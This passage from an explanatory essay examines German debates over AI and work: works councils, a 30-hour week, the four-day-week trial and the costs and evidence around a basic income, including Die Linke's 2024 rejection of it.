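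These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Enforcement has also been a problem in Germany. In June 2026 the Bundestag's digital committee reported on a Green motion to implement the Act faster (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). Delays to the EU rules make works councils more important.

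The Enquete's project group reported that only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020. According to the trade union confederation DGB (2026), two-thirds of employees use AI tools. The figures aren't directly comparable because one covers companies and the other covers employees, but AI has clearly become common at work, and the change has been rapid.

Surveys of managers and works councils in 2024 and 2025 suggest that the same legal rights lead to very different results. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, describes a split in co-determination on AI, with managers and works councils cooperating in some companies and in conflict in others. Three-quarters of the managers and two-thirds of the works councils saw productivity gains from AI, but only a minority of companies used these gains to cut staff. More often, companies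 wanted better products, fewer errors, less overtime and less intense work. This is more encouraging than the Enquete group's warning about intensification, although managers and works councils may not notice all the pressure employees feel.

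## Shorter working time, basic income and redistribution

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and new software removes a quarter of the work, a share within the 12 to 47 percent that Domscheit-Berg gave at Tutzing. The company now needs 3,000 hours a week instead of 4,000. It can produce the same amount by dismissing 25 people and keeping the other 75 at 40 hours, or by keeping all 100 at 30 hours each.

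Domscheit-Berg prefers the second course. According to Evangelische Akademie Tutzing, she said that society had to distribute paid work better and that full employment was "no long-term vision". She also said that good work need not be paid work and that the minimum wage does not protect people from poverty. Unlike shorter hours, a basic income would help people who do useful unpaid work, such as looking after a sick father or mending neighbours' toasters in a repair café.

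Real jobs are harder to share than those in the example. If the software takes over the bookkeeping but not the deliveries, the bookkeepers must learn to drive vans before the company can share out the remaining hours.

She also favoured flexible hours for a reason unrelated to automation. In The Berliner's *It's a WikiLife*, an interview from her Pirate Party years, she described feminism as letting men and women live their working and private lives as they want, and gave the example of a man who is happy to work part-time while his partner earns. It was her husband Daniel who said in the same interview that full employment is so outdated that nobody would want it.

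### The manifesto's demands on working time

The detailed demands come from the joint manifesto in Leibiger. The authors want:

- full-time work of around 30 hours a week, and a right to temporary part-time work when an employee's situation calls for it
- at least two sabbaticals in a working life, for all pay groups and not only for academics
- a right to be unreachable after work
- a right to further training

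They see sabbaticals as a way to prevent stress-related illness and to give people time to retrain or change direction. A 45-year-old bookkeeper could use one to learn a new trade before software takes over bookkeeping. But they do not specify how long a sabbatical would last or who would pay for it, and a low-paid worker with children could hardly afford an unpaid one.

They regard constant availability as a hidden pay cut. An employee who earns 800 euros for a 40-hour week and spends another four hours answering messages effectively earns about 18 euros an hour instead of 20.

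German law already meets some of these demands. Since 2019, employees in companies with more than 45 staff have been able to reduce their hours for one to five years and then return to their old schedule. EU law requires eleven hours of rest a day, but that still allows messages in the evening. In August 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled against a paramedic who, in his free time, had not read a text message about his next shift. A company agreement let the employer fix the details of shifts at short notice, so he had to take note of the message. A right to be unreachable would presumably have protected him.

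The biggest gap in the manifesto's passage on working time is that it does not specify whether people would earn as much for 30 hours as for 40. If pay fell in line with hours, someone on 3,200 euros a month would drop to 2,400. If pay stayed the same, each hour of work would cost the employer a third more.

### What a 30-hour week would require

Cutting the week from 40 to 30 hours removes 25 percent of working time, but making up for the loss takes 33 percent more staff or hourly output. If technology stays the same, a company with 100 full-time employees needs 133 people to cover the same 4,000 hours a week. Raising hourly output by a third instead would take 29 years if productivity grew by 1 percent a year, and 15 years if it grew by 2 percent. Employees would have to take the whole gain as free time, with no real increase in weekly pay. The economy as a whole would need a smaller increase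 in staff or output per hour, because many people already work part-time.

Labour shortage is the most serious objection to introducing a shorter working week soon. A hospital nursing post that must be filled around the clock requires 168 hours a week. That takes 4.2 nurses at 40 hours and 5.6 at 30, before counting holidays and illness. Shorter hours might bring some former nurses back and make full-time work possible for others, which would offset part of the extra need. The manifesto also expresses the hope that better technology will relieve care staff. Because it ties the shorter week to technical progress, a gradual reduction as productivity rises would fit its reasoning better than an immediate cut, though it calls for a "radical" reduction.

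Germany's first large trial of a four-day week shows how far some employers can shorten working hours by reorganising work. Backmann, Hoch and colleagues (2024), in *The 4-Day-Week in Germany*, followed 45 organisations that set out to test shorter hours for six months without cutting pay in proportion. The campaign group 4 Day Week Global and a Berlin consultancy ran the trial, and researchers at the University of Münster evaluated it without outside funding. The organisers turned away companies that wanted to fit 40 hours into four days.

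Weekly hours fell by 3.95 on average, since only about a third of the organisations cut working time by a full 20 percent. Revenue and profit did not differ significantly from the year before, which suggests that people got more done per hour. Smartwatches recorded 89 fewer minutes of stress and 38 more minutes of sleep a week than in the control group. There was no strong evidence that sick leave fell. Two large organisations dropped out. Of the participants, 73 percent planned to continue and 20 percent planned to stop.

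This is encouraging for a modest reduction in hours. For someone who had worked 40 hours, a cut of just under four hours requires about 11 percent more output per hour to maintain total output, compared with about 33 percent for the manifesto's 30-hour week. Employees mainly found the time by reducing distractions, improving processes and changing meetings. Only a quarter reported using new digital tools. A company can't make the same savings twice, so cutting another six hours would be harder. The organisations had also volunteered, and their managers already supported the idea.

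If the same staff do the same work in less time, the company has no reason to hire anyone. A trial that succeeds on these terms therefore doesn't share work with the unemployed, which is a further difficulty for Domscheit-Berg's purposes. Shorter hours could still prevent dismissals where automation is about to make staff redundant, as in the company with 100 employees, but the trial did not test that situation.

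### The case for a basic income

The manifesto calls the basic income a *Demokratiepauschale*, a flat payment that makes democratic participation possible. It argues that people under heavy economic pressure can hardly take part in politics. A mother with two jobs has the same right as anyone else to speak at a council meeting, but she may never have a free evening. The manifesto also presents the payment as protection against the fear of losing one's livelihood, which Domscheit-Berg had described at Tutzing as a danger to democracy.

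A basic income could also make the 30-hour week affordable. If shorter hours cut an employee's take-home pay from 2,400 to 1,800 euros, even a fairly small basic income would make up the difference, depending on how much taxes rose to fund it.

Alongside the basic income, the authors want universal social insurance (*Bürgerversicherung*), which would bring everyone into the same system. They would redistribute the gains from digitalisation through taxes on wealth, high incomes and inheritance. They give no tax rates or revenue estimates in that passage.

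The lecture summary and the manifesto's passages on basic income give no amount for the payment either. In the Pirate Party interview, Domscheit-Berg did address funding, arguing that hundreds of thousands of people worked in benefit offices, and in courts that hear appeals, "only to hand out money". With a basic income, she argued, people would only need to prove that they lived in Germany. But she said she had never seen a statistic on how many officials this involved, and that the Pirates wanted the idea examined in more detail.

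### What it would cost

The German basic income pilot paid each person 1,200 euros a month, or 14,400 euros a year. This amount is not Domscheit-Berg's, but it allows a rough calculation. Paying it to about 83.5 million people would have a gross cost of 1.2 trillion euros a year, or about 1.1 trillion if children under 16 received half.

Savings on administration would cover very little of this. If 300,000 officials each cost the state 80,000 euros a year, abolishing all their posts would save 24 billion euros a year, or 2 percent of the gross cost. The state would probably have to keep many of them. In *DIE LINKE sagt „Nein, danke!“ zum Bedingungslosen Grundeinkommen*, a proposal to The Left's party congress in 2024, Birkwald and Eichberg point out that a flat payment is not enough for people with high rents, serious illnesses or disabilities. Someone would still have to assess their needs.

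The gross cost overstates the burden, however. An engineer who receives 14,400 euros and pays 14,400 euros more in tax is no worse off. The payment would also replace some existing benefits. The better measure is how much money moves from net payers to net recipients.

Birkwald and Eichberg estimate that a plan by basic income supporters in the party would require one trillion euros a year, after deducting the tax-funded benefits it would replace. They compare this with total public spending of 1.95 trillion euros in 2023. Their net figure is almost as high as the gross cost of paying 1,200 euros a month, so they may have assumed a larger payment.

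Taxes on the rich could pay for part of a basic income, but probably not for most of it. Germany raises around 10 billion euros a year from inheritance tax and has not collected a wealth tax since 1997. Raising ten times as much from inheritance tax would cover about a twelfth of the gross cost of a basic income. Most of the rest would have to come from much broader taxes, including taxes on ordinary wages. Funding might become easier in the economy that Domscheit-Berg predicts. If machines did much more of the work, a larger share of income would go to their owners, and taxes on capital could raise more. But wages would then bring in less tax, and more people would depend on the payment.

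A more generous payment soon becomes very expensive. In *Mehrheit sieht würdevolles Leben erst oberhalb von 2000 Euro netto*, a survey analysis from the research institute DIW Berlin, Schupp and Zinn (2026) found that people with less than 2,000 euros a month considered their income too low for a dignified life. Paying everyone that amount would cost 2 trillion euros, slightly more than all public spending in 2023. But the survey measured household income, so a couple with 1,200 euros each would be above the threshold.

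### Whether people would stop working

Netzwerk Grundeinkommen (2017) collected the parties' answers on basic income before the 2017 election. The SPD objected that a basic income devalues the efforts of working people. Another party preferred to support low-paid workers in ways that encourage jobseekers to take a job, arguing that work gives people purpose and a place in society. The disagreement with Domscheit-Berg is partly about values, since she does not think good work has to be paid work. But critics also fear that many people would give up their jobs, which the pilot was able to test.

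DIW Berlin conducted the *Basic Income Pilot Project* jointly with Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that campaigns for basic income. About 140,000 private donors funded payments of 1,200 euros a month to 122 people for three years, starting in 2021. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who did not get the payments. Recipients were chosen at random, so later differences between the groups are good evidence of the payments' effects.

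The recipients did not withdraw from the labour market or significantly reduce their hours. They saved about a third of the money and gave almost 8 percent to charity, family or friends. Their mental health and satisfaction with life improved significantly. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) also used administrative records and found no effect on whether people had a job. Slightly more recipients started training or education, which fits Domscheit-Berg's hope for lifelong learning.

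The same researchers found a small shift towards part-time work that was not statistically significant. If the shift was real, the state would lose revenue worth about 7.5 percent of the payments, or 90 euros per recipient a month. Across 83.5 million people, that would add about 90 billion euros a year to the cost. With only 107 recipients, the study could easily miss a modest effect or exaggerate one.

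These results weaken the claim that an unconditional payment makes people idle, but they apply to a narrow group. The recipients lived alone, were between 21 and 40 and had neither very low nor high incomes. Study leader Jürgen Schupp says in UBIE's *Debunking the Social Hammock Myth* that his team selected about 1,700 participants from more than two million applicants. The recipients also knew the money would stop after three years, which is a good reason to keep a job. A parent with small children who could count on the payment for life might decide differently.

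The pilot also left out the taxes that would fund a basic income, since donors paid for everything, and its 107 recipients were too few to change rents, wages or employers' behaviour. In an automated economy, if Domscheit-Berg is right about the shortage of jobs, a basic income would have to support people who want work and can't find it, possibly for decades. The pilot's recipients, by contrast, lived in a country where employers were complaining about a lack of staff.

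### The quarrel in The Left

When Domscheit-Berg entered the Bundestag, her party group had no common position on a basic income. Die Linke told campaigners in *Zwölf Wahlprüfsteine des Netzwerks Grundeinkommen zur Bundestagwahl 2017* (2017) that its members disagreed about the idea and that it wanted to continue the debate.

In 2022 Die Linke asked its members to choose between explicit support for a basic income and the existing programme, which left the matter open (Die Linke 2022). Jungle World reports that 56.6 percent voted in favour and 38.4 percent against. Turnout was 33.2 percent, above the required 25, so the result obliged the party executive to draft a change to the programme. But the roughly 10,600 people who voted yes made up fewer than one in five members.

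Die Linke's executive put its draft to the party congress in Halle in October 2024. The party's *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen* proposed a payment high enough to prevent poverty, on top of pensions and other social insurance. The payment would be funded by redistribution from rich to poor and combined with a minimum wage and a right to take part in working life.

Birkwald and Eichberg asked the same congress to reject the idea. Their supporters included Sören Pellmann, who then led The Left's MPs in the Bundestag, including Domscheit-Berg. Birkwald and Eichberg also disputed the forecast behind her argument, saying that every earlier prediction that technology would make work run out had been wrong and that there was a shortage of hundreds of thousands of care workers. They expected a fairer distribution of income to create more jobs, because people with more money buy more goods and services.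 They wanted shorter working hours and a sanction-free minimum income for people in need.

They also wrote that no trade union supported a basic income. One reason they gave was that employers would try to deduct it from wages, so taxpayers would be subsidising companies. Supporters reply that people with a basic income can turn down bad jobs, which forces employers to offer better ones. Birkwald and Eichberg doubted this, because many nurses had already cut their hours or left the profession without conditions improving much. Bernhard and colleagues show that economic theory allows either outcome. A minimum wage, which the executive's draft included, would at least limit how far employers could cut pay.

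The congress voted down the basic income, according to Particle.news' *German Left Party Rejects Universal Basic Income Proposal*. The new party chair, Ines Schwerdtner, cited the cost of a trillion euros a year and promised to return to the subject after the next federal election. The party's programme for that election did include a four-day week, according to Hacker's (2024) *Mietendeckel und Vier-Tage-Woche*.

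Some Greens, members of Domscheit-Berg's first party, have since linked automation to a basic income. LAG Grundeinkommen NDS (2026), a Green working group in Lower Saxony, drafted a proposal for the party's congress in December 2026 that presents a basic income as the Greens' answer to AI and the future of work.
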